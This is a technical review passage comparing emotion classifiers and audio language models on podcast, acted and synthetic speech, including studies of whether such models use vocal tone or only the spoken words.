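VoxEmo took its classifier scores from an older benchmark, which sometimes used different clips. In October 2026 Bellver-Soler and colleagues avoided this problem by running every system on the same 3,113 clips from MSP-Podcast. They compared four trained classifiers, six zero-shot audio language models and one audio language model that they fine-tuned. They also tested their own system, ASOM, which takes questions in text like a general model but learns from labelled clips like a classifier. The best zero-shot model came close to a fine-tuned WavLM classifier at naming the emotion, but its probabilities fitted the listeners' votes less well than giving the same answer for every clip would have.

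### The clips and the systems

The clips come from a development portion of MSP-Podcast, which contains 28,759 clips by 553 speakers who do not appear in the training portion. Because the language models are slow, the team tested all systems on a smaller sample balanced by speaker. Scores on the full portion fell within the same margins of error.

Three of the classifiers were trained on MSP-Podcast's training clips. One is WavLM with all its layers fine-tuned, and another is a small network on top of HTSAT, a general-purpose audio encoder. The third, DeepSER, combines two speech encoders with two text encoders that read an automatic transcript. The team used the fourth, emotion2vec+, as released. The zero-shot models received the eight emotions as lettered options with short descriptions, in the same wording as ASOM.

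The team had also used the development portion to choose between versions of their models. This probably favours the systems they trained, especially ASOM, over the zero-shot models.

### Choosing the right emotion

The table gives macro-F1 on a scale from 0 to 1, with 95% intervals. The team computed the intervals by randomly resampling the speakers many times and recalculating the score each time. Lower log loss is better.

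| System | Macro-F1 | 95% interval | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASOM with a transcript (earlier version) | 0.402 | 0.365–0.440 | 1.473 |
| DeepSER, classifier | 0.400 | 0.369–0.429 | 1.544 |
| ASOM | 0.383 | 0.353–0.412 | 1.507 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, fine-tuned with LoRA | 0.357 | 0.332–0.382 | 1.485 |
| WavLM, fine-tuned classifier | 0.333 | 0.302–0.364 | 1.528 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, zero-shot | 0.311 | 0.287–0.334 | 2.332 |
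| Qwen2-Audio, zero-shot | 0.283 | 0.259–0.307 | 2.097 |
| HTSAT classifier | 0.259 | 0.240–0.277 | 1.672 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, zero-shot | 0.256 | 0.235–0.273 | 2.283 |
| Phi-4-multimodal, zero-shot | 0.239 | 0.219–0.263 | 2.466 |
| emotion2vec+, off the shelf | 0.235 | 0.211–0.255 | 4.361 |
| Voxtral-Mini-3B, zero-shot | 0.202 | 0.182–0.219 | 2.864 |
| Audio Flamingo 3, zero-shot | 0.160 | 0.145–0.177 | 2.306 |

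Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the best of the six zero-shot models, trails the WavLM classifier by 0.022, and their intervals overlap. The experiment therefore does not show that the classifier is better, although a direct test of the difference on the same clips might. Omni-7B was also chosen as the best model after the results were known, and four of the other five score clearly below WavLM.

On these podcasts, Omni-7B and Qwen2-Audio both outscored emotion2vec+, a specialised emotion classifier, without any training by the team. A ready-made emotion classifier may therefore perform worse than a general model, at least on natural speech.

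Audio Flamingo 3 came last, with 0.160, although it had outscored Qwen2-Audio on a different part of this corpus in VoxEmo. The two studies prompted the models differently, which probably explains much of the reversal, so the ranking of the zero-shot models is less certain than their narrow intervals suggest.

Fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5-Omni-3B's score from 0.256 to 0.357, slightly above WavLM's. The two highest-scoring systems also receive a transcript. ASOM scored well above every zero-shot model, but its interval overlaps those of the fine-tuned Omni-3B, DeepSER and WavLM.

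### Fitting the listeners' votes

All six zero-shot models had higher losses (2.097 to 2.864) than the constant answer that repeats how common each emotion is overall (1.863). The constant answer has the advantage of using frequencies from labelled data, which zero-shot models are not given. But all six also did worse than assigning equal probability to all eight emotions, which requires no data and has a loss of ln 8, or 2.079.

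These numbers are easier to read after taking the exponential of the negative loss, which gives the geometric mean of the probabilities that a system assigned to the emotions listeners chose.

| Answer | Average probability of a listener's choice |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, fine-tuned | 22.6% |
| ASOM | 22.2% |
| Constant answer | 15.5% |
| Equal probabilities | 12.5% |
| Qwen2-Audio, zero-shot | 12.3% |
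| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, zero-shot | 9.7% |
| emotion2vec+ | 1.3% |

A model can name the right emotion and still lose to the constant answer. Suppose that three of five listeners hear a clip as neutral and two as sad. A model gives neutral 95% and divides the rest evenly among the other seven emotions, so that sad gets 0.7%. Its loss is

−0.6 ln 0.95 − 0.4 ln 0.0071 = 2.01

A constant prediction of 35% neutral and 10% sad has a loss of 1.55. The model chose the majority emotion but gave almost no probability to what two of the five listeners heard.

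The poor losses therefore show that the zero-shot models' probabilities are miscalibrated, not that the models fail to perceive emotion. When a model gives an emotion a probability of 95%, the chance that a listener would agree is not 95%. Anyone who uses such a model to flag callers as angry above some threshold would need labelled recordings to find out how often listeners would agree with the flags.

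Specialised classifiers can be overconfident too, as emotion2vec+ has by far the worst loss in the table. Fine-tuning can reduce overconfidence. When the team fine-tuned Omni-3B on the listeners' votes instead of single labels, its loss fell from 2.283 to 1.485, slightly better than ASOM's.

### How ASOM works

ASOM stands for Audio System One Model, after "System One", the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's name for fast, intuitive thinking. A user sends a clip with one or more questions, each asking for a choice between options, a level on a scale, or a yes or no. ASOM scores every possible answer against the clip and returns a probability for each, instead of generating text.

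The process has four steps:

1. The software writes each option as a short text that contains the question, the option's name and a description. A small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, converts this text into a vector.
2. The Whisper encoder processes the clip. ASOM takes the output of four of its 32 layers, averages it over the whole clip and over 64 time segments, and combines the results into one vector.
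3. A small network, called the reader, maps both vectors to 256 numbers and scales them to length 1.
4. The reader computes a score for each option, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

The score of option j is

s_j = 8 cos(c_j, a) + b(c_j)

where c_j is the option's vector and a is the clip's. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The term b depends only on the option and reflects how often listeners chose such an option in the training data.

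For example, suppose three options have cosines of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, and b is 0. Their scores are 4.8, 4.0 and 2.4, which give probabilities of 65%, 29% and 6%. If the user removes the third option, the first two rise to 69% and 31%, and the ratio between them stays the same. A language model processes all the options together, so removing one can change how it ranks the rest.

Training updates the reader's 6.2 million parameters and leaves Whisper and the language model frozen. The training data come from three corpora that publish each listener's votes: 169,000 clips from MSP-Podcast, the acted English clips of CREMA-D, and Emozionalmente, an acted Italian corpus. The target for each question is the share of listeners who gave each answer.

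These shares are rough because only about five listeners voted on each clip. To smooth them, the team trained 32 auxiliary readers, each on a training set with one part left out, and used each reader to predict the votes for the clips left out of its training. The team then used the averages of these predictions as a second target alongside the real votes. Leaving out this step raised the log loss by 0.019.

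Describing emotions in words did not reduce ASOM's accuracy. Its macro-F1 was 0.382 with the texts and 0.379 when the team replaced them with one learned vector per emotion, as in an ordinary classifier. Much of ASOM's lead over the WavLM classifier must therefore come from its encoder and training.

Users can change what ASOM is asked to detect by editing the emotion names and descriptions, without retraining it. On 1,000 of the clips, the team replaced every emotion name with a synonym and paraphrased every description. ASOM's macro-F1 fell from 0.398 to 0.360, still higher than the fine-tuned Omni-3B (0.349) and the zero-shot Omni-7B (0.282). The descriptions matter, since ASOM scored 0.335 with the eight names alone.

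Emotions outside the training labels are harder to recognise. The team asked yes-or-no questions about eight new emotion words and measured how often a system gave a higher probability to a clip with the emotion than to one without it. Guessing would score 50%. ASOM scored 71%, about the same as the zero-shot Omni-7B (72%) and below the fine-tuned Omni-3B (76%).

In two other collections, with 38 and 23 emotions, ASOM again ranked the labels fairly well but almost never chose the right one (macro-F1 of 0.018), because the term b favours emotions seen in training. So ASOM is more flexible than a classifier, but it can't replace a general model for arbitrary questions about a recording.

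### Why podcast scores stay low

The best systems in the comparison score only about 0.40, and the winner of a public competition on the same corpus, the Interspeech 2025 challenge, scored at a similar level. Participants received 84,260 training clips and 31,961 validation clips from MSP-Podcast. The 3,200 test clips had hidden labels and were divided evenly among the eight emotions. The winning system, described in *MEDUSA* (Chatzichristodoulou, Kosmopoulou and colleagues, 2025), scored 0.432, and the organisers' WavLM classifier scored 0.329.

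MEDUSA combines 14 versions of DeepSER, the classifier that Bellver-Soler and colleagues later tested. Each version has a separate small network for each encoder, and further layers merge the networks' intermediate and final results. Merging only the final results lowered macro-F1 by 6%, and replacing the listeners' votes with single labels lowered it by 8%. Training on votes also let the team keep about 20,000 clips on which listeners had not agreed.

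*ABHINAYA* (Dutta, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that takes a majority vote among two speech models, two text models and one model that receives both speech and text. The system came fourth among 166 submissions with a score of 0.418. The team finished training one of the five models after the deadline, and the organisers then scored the completed system at 0.440.

Their results for individual emotions help explain the low averages. The table gives F1 on a scale of 0 to 100 for a validation set with 326 clips of each emotion. The team fine-tuned SALMONN-13B, an audio language model, and used LLaMA-3.3-70B, a text model, zero-shot on automatic transcripts.

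| Emotion | WavLM | SALMONN-13B | LLaMA, words only | All five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 55.9 | 62.9 | 40.0 | 62.8 |
| Sad | 50.6 | 51.5 | 40.7 | 55.6 |
| Angry | 49.7 | 50.6 | 32.5 | 51.5 |
| Surprise | 34.9 | 37.3 | 32.9 | 42.8 |
| Neutral | 33.1 | 37.1 | 31.2 | 40.3 |
| Contempt | 20.0 | 13.7 | 22.4 | 22.9 |
| Disgust | 18.9 | 31.5 | 33.3 | 36.1 |
| Fear | 12.2 | 16.8 | 29.2 | 26.4 |

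Both speech models recognise happiness, sadness and anger about half the time or better, but they are poor at contempt and fear. Both emotions are rare in the training data, where neutral clips outnumber fearful ones by almost 26 to 1. The text model was not trained on this imbalanced data, which may be one reason it does better on fear. Podcast speakers may also express fear more clearly in their words than in their voices.

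The pattern also explains why systems that combine audio and text models succeed. Naini, Goncalves and colleagues (2025) highlight this combination as an effective approach in the organisers' summary, *The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions*. The strongest specialised classifiers on natural speech therefore also use the words spoken.

### What fine-tuning changes elsewhere

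Before fine-tuning, SALMONN-13B scored 18.6 on the balanced validation set, where random guessing would give 12.5. Fine-tuning raised this to 37.7. On the hidden test set, the fine-tuned model scored 35.3, compared with 33.0 for the team's WavLM classifier. This small gain of 2.3 points is close to the 2.4 points by which the fine-tuned Omni-3B beat WavLM on the same corpus in the comparison by Bellver-Soler and colleagues.

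It is debatable whether the fine-tuned SALMONN-13B is still a general model. Dutta and colleagues replaced the layer that generates text with a classification layer that has eight outputs. The resulting classifier has 13 billion parameters, about 40 times as many as WavLM, and can no longer answer other questions.

A larger language model does not always help either. The smaller, 7-billion-parameter version of SALMONN scored 33.9 on the podcast validation set, below the larger version. But Dutta (2026), in *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language*, found that it did slightly better than the larger version on both IEMOCAP and MELD.

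The advantage over speech encoders was larger in a test of attitudes. *SpeechSense* (Ma, Cui and King, 2026) used eight labels: confident, nervous, warm, apathetic, passionate, impatient, sarcastic and neutral. The team used a language model to write sentences meant to fit any of these attitudes, and a commercial speech synthesiser to speak them in 30 voices. People listened to 960 clips, and the team kept 669 for the test, nearly all because most listeners agreed on the attitude. The team used another 1,522 synthetic clips, which nobody checked, for training.

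| System | Macro-F1 before training | Macro-F1 after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, audio | 3.0 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, audio | 1.3 | 53.4 |
| Whisper | 5.0 | 45.1 |
| HuBERT | 3.9 | 43.8 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 3.2 | 42.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, text only | 6.2 | 22.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, text only | 3.8 | 19.7 |

Ma, Cui and King conclude from the first column that none of the models can recognise such attitudes without training. The column is weak evidence for this. Speech encoders such as HuBERT cannot answer a question until someone adds an output layer, so their scores before training presumably come from an untrained layer.

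The scores for the Omni models are also suspicious. Omni-3B got 3.7% of the audio clips right, whereas always giving the same label would get at least 11%. Many of its answers may have matched no label, or it too may have answered through an untrained layer. Ordinary prompting might give a much better result.

The second column, where the models had the same training clips, is more informative. The multimodal models scored 8 to 14 points higher than the speech encoders. The difference was especially large for impatient and passionate speech, which are both energetic, though impatience is negative and passion is positive. Ma, Cui and King suggest that the language model helps to tell them apart.

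Some of this help may come from the words. The sentences were supposed to be neutral, but the team generated a separate set for each attitude. Omni-7B got 27% of the clips right from the text alone, about twice the rate of guessing. The training and test clips also share 30 voices and a synthesiser, so a system could learn how sarcasm sounds in this synthesiser's speech without learning how it sounds in human speech.

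Spanish recordings gave the opposite result. *A Comparative Study of Audio-Language Models for Speech Emotion Recognition in Spanish* (Gómez-Navalón, Pan and colleagues, July 2026) tested several ways of adapting audio language models to MEACorpus, a collection of Spanish speech from YouTube. Fine-tuning reached a macro-F1 of 83.3. A hybrid system that chooses which prediction to follow based on its confidence for each emotion reached 83.6. Both scored below the specialised classifier published for the corpus, which reached 87.7.

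Specialised classifiers may be further ahead than this. In *Spanish Speech Emotion Recognition (SER)*, Mares reports an F1 score of 92.5 on MEACorpus for classifiers built on speech encoders. He tested on one speaker at a time after training on all the others, so his score isn't directly comparable with the other scores.

Whether a fine-tuned general model beats a classifier thus depends on the corpus. The general model leads slightly on podcasts and by more on synthetic attitudes, but trails by at least four points on Spanish speech.

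### Recordings unlike the training data

Someone who wants to analyse a stranger's voice messages has no labelled clips from the same source, so a classifier must work on speech unlike its training data. One might expect a general model to do better in this case.

In *HyPASE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained systems only on MELD and tested them on three English corpora. HyPASE, their method for fine-tuning Qwen2-Audio, trains about 0.12% as many parameters as the model contains. SAVEE is another corpus of acted speech. The figures are percentages of correct answers, so they can't be compared with the macro-F1 scores above.

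| System | RAVDESS | SAVEE | IEMOCAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT classifier, trained on MELD | 25.0 | 31.5 | 44.6 |
| WavLM classifier, trained on MELD | 33.9 | 34.1 | 48.6 |
| data2vec 2.0 classifier, trained on MELD | 34.2 | 37.8 | 47.4 |
| Whisper classifier, trained on MELD | 40.7 | 42.2 | 46.1 |
| Qwen2-Audio, zero-shot | 50.4 | 30.8 | 51.5 |
| Qwen2-Audio, fine-tuned on MELD with HyPASE | 56.3 | 66.7 | 76.1 |

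The classifiers lose much of their accuracy on datasets they weren't trained on. A Whisper classifier gets 72.9% right on IEMOCAP when trained on that dataset, compared with 46.1% when trained on MELD. Zero-shot Qwen2-Audio beats all four classifiers on RAVDESS and IEMOCAP but is the worst system on SAVEE.

Differences in labels put the classifiers at a disadvantage. RAVDESS has eight labels and MELD only seven, so a classifier trained on MELD cannot give at least one of the RAVDESS labels. Qwen2-Audio received the correct list of emotions in its prompt. Its training data may also have included these corpora.

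In the last row, fine-tuning on television dialogue raised Qwen2-Audio's accuracy on SAVEE from 31% to 67%. This gain resembles the model's jump on CREMA-D in VoxEmo, and the same two explanations are possible.

Bellver-Soler and colleagues ran a broader test with 21 corpora that ASOM was not trained on. The test covers 20,585 clips in 13 languages, and each corpus keeps its own three to ten labels. Guessing would give an average macro-F1 of 0.172.

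| System | Average macro-F1 on 21 corpora |
|---|---|
| emotion2vec+ | 0.667 |
| ASOM | 0.433 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, fine-tuned on podcasts | 0.402 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, zero-shot | 0.313 |
| Qwen2-Audio, zero-shot | 0.303 |
| Audio Flamingo 3, zero-shot | 0.222 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, zero-shot | 0.205 |

The score for emotion2vec+ is inflated because its developers fine-tuned it on the corpora in *EmoBox*, which include 17 of the 21 test corpora. On the other four, Bellver-Soler and colleagues found that it performed about as well as ASOM. Its score of 0.235 on podcasts is probably a better guide to how well it would perform on new kinds of natural speech.

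ASOM beat the zero-shot models here, but on MELD the general model usually won. The amount and variety of training data may explain the difference. MELD has fewer than 14,000 clips, all from television, whereas ASOM was trained on 169,000 podcast clips and two acted corpora. The variant of ASOM with one learned vector per emotion, which is in effect a classifier, still averaged 0.417 on the unseen corpora. So a classifier with enough varied training data can beat zero-shot models of this size on unfamiliar recordings.

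Much of that result comes from the acted corpora. Without CREMA-D and Emozionalmente, ASOM's average fell from 0.440 in an earlier version to 0.362. That is still above every zero-shot model, but below Omni-3B, a general model apparently fine-tuned on podcasts alone. Omni-3B might therefore transfer better than ASOM if both had the same training data.

Training ASOM to match clips with written labels, as models such as CLSP do, improved its transfer but worsened its calibration. Its average on the unseen corpora rose by 0.067, but on podcasts its macro-F1 fell by 0.053 and its log loss rose by 0.369, to slightly above that of the constant answer.

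## Whether the models hear the voice or read the words

Angry people often say angry things, so an audio language model can name the emotion in many recordings from the words alone. A good score on podcasts or television dialogue therefore doesn't show that the model used the voice. Tests with neutral words can show whether it did. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "it's raining again today", which a speaker can say happily or sadly. Both versions have the same transcript, so a system that uses only the words must give the same answer to both.

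### LISTEN, a test that separates words from tone

*Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduces LISTEN, a benchmark built on this principle. The team presented it at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, in March 2026. LISTEN has 7,939 multiple-choice questions in four conditions, and its clips last 3.5 seconds on average.

| Condition | Questions | Recordings |
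|---|---|---|
| Neutral words, emotional voice | 3,428 | Acted corpora with fixed sentences, such as RAVDESS and CREMA-D |
| Matching words and voice | 3,155 | IEMOCAP, MELD, MSP-Podcast and two others |
| Conflicting words and voice | 381 | Sarcastic lines from television shows |
| No words | 975 | Laughs, sighs and similar sounds from IEMOCAP |

In the first three conditions, a model receives the transcript, the sound or both, and the correct answer can change with the input. A neutral sentence spoken angrily should be labelled neutral if the model has only the transcript and angry if it has the sound. In one sarcastic clip, the speaker says "You're right, the party's fantastic", and the correct answer is excitement for the words and anger for the voice.

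The team tested six models, all from 2025. One of them, Qwen3-Instruct, accepts only text and serves as a comparison. They measured accuracy against three kinds of chance. Uniform guessing picks every label equally often, and a constant answer always gives the most common label. The third baseline keeps the model's own answering habits but ignores the clip:

expected accuracy = Σ_i p_i q_i

Here p_i is the share of the model's answers that name emotion i, and q_i is the share of clips for which i is correct. Suppose a model answers "neutral" 80% of the time and "angry" 20% of the time, on a test where 20% of the clips are neutral and 30% are angry. If its answers didn't depend on the clips, it would score 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 22%.

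The table gives accuracy in per cent for the five models that accept sound.

| Condition and input | Uniform guess | Constant answer | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Qwen3-Omni-30B | Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral words: text | 12.5 | 100 | 85.4 | 85.4 | 81.2 | 82.5 | 96.6 |
| Neutral words: sound | 12.5 | 16.9 | 34.0 | 29.3 | 16.5 | 25.6 | 34.9 |
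| Neutral words: both | 12.5 | 16.9 | 19.8 | 25.3 | 15.2 | 24.6 | 41.7 |
| Matching: text | 6.7 | 26.5 | 36.4 | 38.7 | 31.0 | 36.6 | 38.8 |
| Matching: sound | 6.7 | 26.5 | 36.6 | 42.4 | 36.0 | 30.7 | 37.6 |
| Matching: both | 6.7 | 26.5 | 38.6 | 43.1 | 36.0 | 38.9 | 40.2 |
| Conflicting: text | 10.0 | 39.0 | 34.0 | 34.6 | 31.0 | 33.1 | 31.8 |
| Conflicting: sound | 10.0 | 39.0 | 38.5 | 37.4 | 36.0 | 35.8 | 36.9 |
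| Conflicting: both | 10.0 | 39.0 | 39.1 | 39.1 | 36.0 | 38.0 | 42.6 |
| No words: sound | 12.5 | 32.6 | 22.7 | 21.0 | 22.7 | 18.0 | 15.7 |

Qwen3-Instruct scored 66.6%, 33.5% and 38.0% on the three sets of transcripts. The 6.7% uniform baseline for matching cues is too low, because it assumes 15 labels but the questions offered at most ten.

The second row is the cleanest test of whether the models use the voice, because the words in those clips don't indicate the emotion. Qwen2.5-Omni and Gemini 2.5 Pro got about twice as many clips right as a constant answer would, and three times as many as expected from how often they gave each answer. These two models therefore do get some information from the voice, so Chen and colleagues' conclusion that current models largely "transcribe" rather than "listen" is too strong for them. But they still recognise emotion from the voice poorly. Gemini 2.5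 Pro recognised 40% of the angry clips and labelled 43% of them neutral.

Adding a transcript lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy from 34.0% to 19.8%, although the transcript only repeated neutral words already in the recording. The share of angry clips the model recognised fell from 38% to 11%. Qwen2-Audio also did worse in VoxEmo when the prompt made it write a transcript first. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved by seven points, so written words do not always outweigh vocal cues.

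When words and voice agreed, adding the sound to the transcript raised accuracy by only one to five points. When they conflicted, only Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly did better than always giving the same answer, and by at most 14 questions. With the sound, the models did detect something in the sarcastic clips, but they often answered "ridicule" or "frustration" whatever the specific emotion was.

The results for wordless sounds are hard to trust. In one example from Chen and colleagues, the clip contains only laughter, but the model is asked about "the literal meaning of this statement". It answered "happiness", which was marked wrong because the label was "excitement".

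### Scores from transcripts alone

In most recordings outside a laboratory, the words are informative too. As a control, Bellver-Soler and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the best of their zero-shot models, only the transcripts of their podcast clips. Its macro-F1 was 0.261, which is 84% of the 0.311 it scored with the sound.

The control shows that the sound added little to what the words already gave. It does not show that 84% of the model's correct answers came from the words, because voice and words usually convey the same emotion, and the model may have used the voice in some clips where the words would have been enough. Finding out would require testing the same clips with the words made unintelligible.

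Bellver-Soler and colleagues also sorted the 21 corpora that ASOM had not trained on by whether their transcripts reveal the emotion. In 17 of them, mostly acted with fixed sentences, a model given only the transcript did no better than chance. On these, the best zero-shot model, Qwen2-Audio, scored 0.281 and ASOM scored 0.419. On the other four, whose transcripts reveal the emotion, the best general model scored 0.550 and ASOM scored 0.494. The researchers conclude that the general models rely mostly on the words, while ASOM uses the sound of the voice.

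Training can make a model rely more on the voice. On the 17 corpora with uninformative words, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B scored 0.156 as released and 0.374 after fine-tuning on podcasts. The fine-tuned model must have used the voice, and its score was much closer to ASOM's than to its own earlier score.

Jing and Laban (2026), in *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, applied a similar control to OpenAI's commercial model gpt-audio-1.5. They used a short prompt and a longer one with descriptions of each emotion and instructions for resolving conflicts between words and voice. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

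| Corpus and prompt | Transcript only | Transcript and sound |
|---|---|---|
| eNTERFACE, short | 84.7 | 87.3 |
| eNTERFACE, long | 81.4 | 90.7 |
| MELD, short | 59.7 | 58.0 |
| MELD, long | 60.6 | 54.0 |

On MELD, the model did slightly or clearly worse with the sound than without it. The model did use the sound, which led it to the right answer despite a misleading transcript in almost a quarter of the clips where words and voice disagreed. Because it did worse overall, the sound must have turned at least as many right answers wrong in other clips.

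The high scores on eNTERFACE come from its sentences, which its makers wrote to express particular emotions. A simple classifier given only these sentences can identify every emotion. This also explains why, in VoxEmo, asking for a transcript helped Qwen2-Audio on eNTERFACE but hurt it on most other acted corpora. The sound helped gpt-audio-1.5 on eNTERFACE, but the test has only about 130 clips, so the gain with the short prompt is only a few more correct answers.

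Jing and Laban also measured how much the words and voice disagree in each clip. They estimated valence, arousal and dominance once from a dictionary of emotional words and once from the sound, then scored the disagreement by the distance between the two estimates. When gpt-audio-1.5 had both inputs, each additional standard deviation of disagreement raised the odds of an error by 15% to 25%, depending on the corpus.

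They attribute this to the difficulty of combining two conflicting sources. Their results for CMU-MOSEI, a corpus of online video monologues, do not fit that explanation well, because the odds rose by 20% with the sound and by 22% without it. A conflict with the voice cannot explain the rise when the model received no sound. Clips with a large disagreement may simply be harder.

### Choosing a reply that fits the tone

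A model may recognise an emotion when asked to name it and still fail to act on it. Miller, Chandra and Saligrama tested this in *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (August 2026) with what they call counterfactual audits. They had a speech synthesiser say the same words in two tones and wrote one suitable reply for each. A model heard one version and chose between the two replies. Because the words are the same in both versions, a model that uses only the words will be right half the time.

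The single-utterance test has 378 such questions, built from 189 neutral sentences. Another test has 1,000 questions and uses whole conversations in which an assistant fails to do something the user wanted. The user becomes frustrated at one of two points, and the right reply addresses the failure that caused the frustration. In an easier variant of both tests, the model hears both versions and matches each to its reply.

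The table gives the models' accuracy in per cent when they were prompted to focus on the user's tone or on the point where the tone changed.

| Judge | Utterance, choose | Utterance, match | Conversation, choose | Conversation, match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65.3 | 91.0 | 51.6 | 66.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.1 | 86.0 | 54.5 | 65.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.7 | 83.1 | 53.0 | 79.4 |
| GPT-4o | 53.8 | 55.9 | 49.2 | 51.6 |
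| Voxtral-Small-24B | 53.2 | 54.0 | 49.7 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 47.1 | 54.1 | 51.1 | 48.4 |
| Median human listener | 63 | not tested | 90 | not tested |

The Gemini models can clearly distinguish two tones, since they match most utterances correctly when given both versions. They do much worse with only one version, as do people, and neither then has the speaker's normal voice for comparison. Seven students scored between 54% and 72% on single utterances, and the best model did about as well as the median listener.

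Conversations supply that comparison, and human listeners used it to score between 87.5% and 94%, while no model scored above 54.5%. This gap is the strongest sign in the audits that the models fail to use vocal evidence that is plainly there.

To find where the models failed, Miller and colleagues then asked each one two further questions. In one, they asked it to name the user's emotion. In the other, they stated the emotion in writing and asked for the right reply. On single utterances, Gemini 3 Pro still chose the wrong reply in 26% of the cases where it had answered both questions correctly. GPT-4o more often failed to identify the emotion. Repeating the experiment with human recordings gave very similar patterns, so the synthetic voices probably didn't cause the errors.

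### When text contradicts the voice

Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues (2026), in *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict*, paired recordings with written text that contradicted the voice. A woman's voice might come with a transcript that presents the speaker as a man, or an angry voice with cheerful text. Across six models, the answers matched the text in 78% of these conflicts on average, and in 86% excluding sarcasm.

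These averages combine failures to recognise what the voice conveys with failures to use it when the text conflicts. Three of the six models were at or near chance when identifying emotions from the voice alone, so they had little usable information from it to weigh against the text. Qwen2-Audio identified 54% of the emotions from the voice, compared with 12.5% for guessing, yet it followed the text in almost 99% of the conflicts over emotion and 95% of those over the speaker's sex.

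To find out why, the team examined the vectors inside Qwen2-Audio with a probe. A probe is a simple classifier trained on the vectors from one layer of a network while the network's parameters stay fixed. If it can predict an attribute, the vectors contain information about that attribute. From the thirteenth layer of the speech encoder onwards, the probe identified the speaker's sex in every clip, and it still did so after the projection into the language model. The model therefore gave the answer in the text even though the correct one was available to it.

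Making the audio vectors up to five times stronger did not help, and at the highest setting the model could no longer do the task. Results improved when the team blocked attention to the false statement in the model's middle layers while it wrote a free-form answer. Attention is the operation language models use to draw on earlier parts of their input. The model had named the wrong sex every time, but with attention blocked it named the right one in 57% of its answers and the wrong one in the rest. The test covered only about 30 clips for each kind of conflict.

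Research on conflicts between written text and spoken words is consistent with this. Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Wins the Conflict?* that text suppresses the model's representation of the audio without erasing it. *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (2026) reports that four models answered 77% to 97% of questions correctly from audio alone, but often followed the text when it contradicted the audio. Further training of the component that passes sound to the language model did not fix this, but changing the language model's own behaviour did.

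A false written statement is an extreme case, and trusting it is sometimes sensible. But the tendency to trust text matters for anyone who asks such a model about a recording, because the model may simply repeat assumptions in the question. For example, "Why is this man upset?" assumes that the speaker is a man and that he is upset.

### Where the vocal information gets lost

Models may miss the tone of voice because the speech encoder removes it before the language model receives anything. Whisper is trained to transcribe speech, which does not directly reward keeping the tone. *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026) tries to fix this by retraining Whisper to reconstruct the sound as well as transcribe it, so that its vectors retain more of the voice.

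The other explanation is that the information reaches the language model, but the model makes little use of it. Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Heard but Not Heeded*, tested both explanations with recordings of four speakers saying the same sentences in seven styles, including happy, sad, whispering and laughing. They trained probes on three speakers and tested them on the fourth. They also asked each model to describe the tone, and sorted its answers by keyword. With seven styles, random guessing would score 14.3%.

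| Stage | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, best encoder layer | 82% | 85% |
| Probe, after the projection | 79% | 81% |
| Probe, last layer of the language model | 79% | 74% |
| The model's own answer | 20% | 54% |

Little information is lost by the last layer, and most of the drop occurs when the model answers. The original Whisper encoder also reached about 83%.

Part of the gap comes from how the comparison was made. The probes were trained on the seven styles, while the models had to describe them in their own words. Omni often described sad speech as "sleepy", which is reasonable but was counted as wrong. There was no keyword for careful enunciation, one of the seven styles. But Qwen2-Audio recognised only 1% of the whispered clips, even though the prompt included whispering as an example.

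Koduru and colleagues also measured whether the answers follow the sentence or the style. Normalised mutual information (NMI) is 0 when two variables are unrelated and 1 when each determines the other. With t for the tone the model names, x for the sentence and e for the style, their ratio is

NMI(t, x) / (NMI(t, x) + NMI(t, e))

For Qwen2-Audio, the ratio is 0.234 / (0.234 + 0.006), or 0.98, so its answers depend almost entirely on the sentence. It described "Go to hell!" as angry or disgusted in six of the seven styles. For Omni, the ratio is 0.27. The measure exaggerates the influence of words because there are many more sentences than styles, but a corrected version ranked the two models in the same order.

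This seems to contradict Bellver-Soler and colleagues, who found that Omni-7B relies mostly on the words and that Qwen2-Audio does better when the words are neutral. The material may explain part of the difference. Omni recognised 94% of whispers and 85% of laughing speech, which sound very different from ordinary talk, but only 44% of happy and 30% of sad speech. Whether a model relies on the voice or the words also depends to some extent on the prompt, which may have handicapped Qwen2-Audio. The prompt's first question was "What is the person saying?", and asking for the words also hurt Qwen2-Audio on CREMA-D in VoxEmo.

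Results from Yang and colleagues suggest that less of this information survives inside the language model. Their probes for age, sex and emotion in Qwen2.5-Omni and another open model, Kimi-Audio, worked well in the first seven of 28 layers. Accuracy dropped at the eighth layer, where information about the meaning of the request became much stronger, and was near chance by the last layer. However, these probes had only 100 recordings per category, compared with roughly 10,000 recordings in the study by Koduru and colleagues, so they may have missed information that was there.

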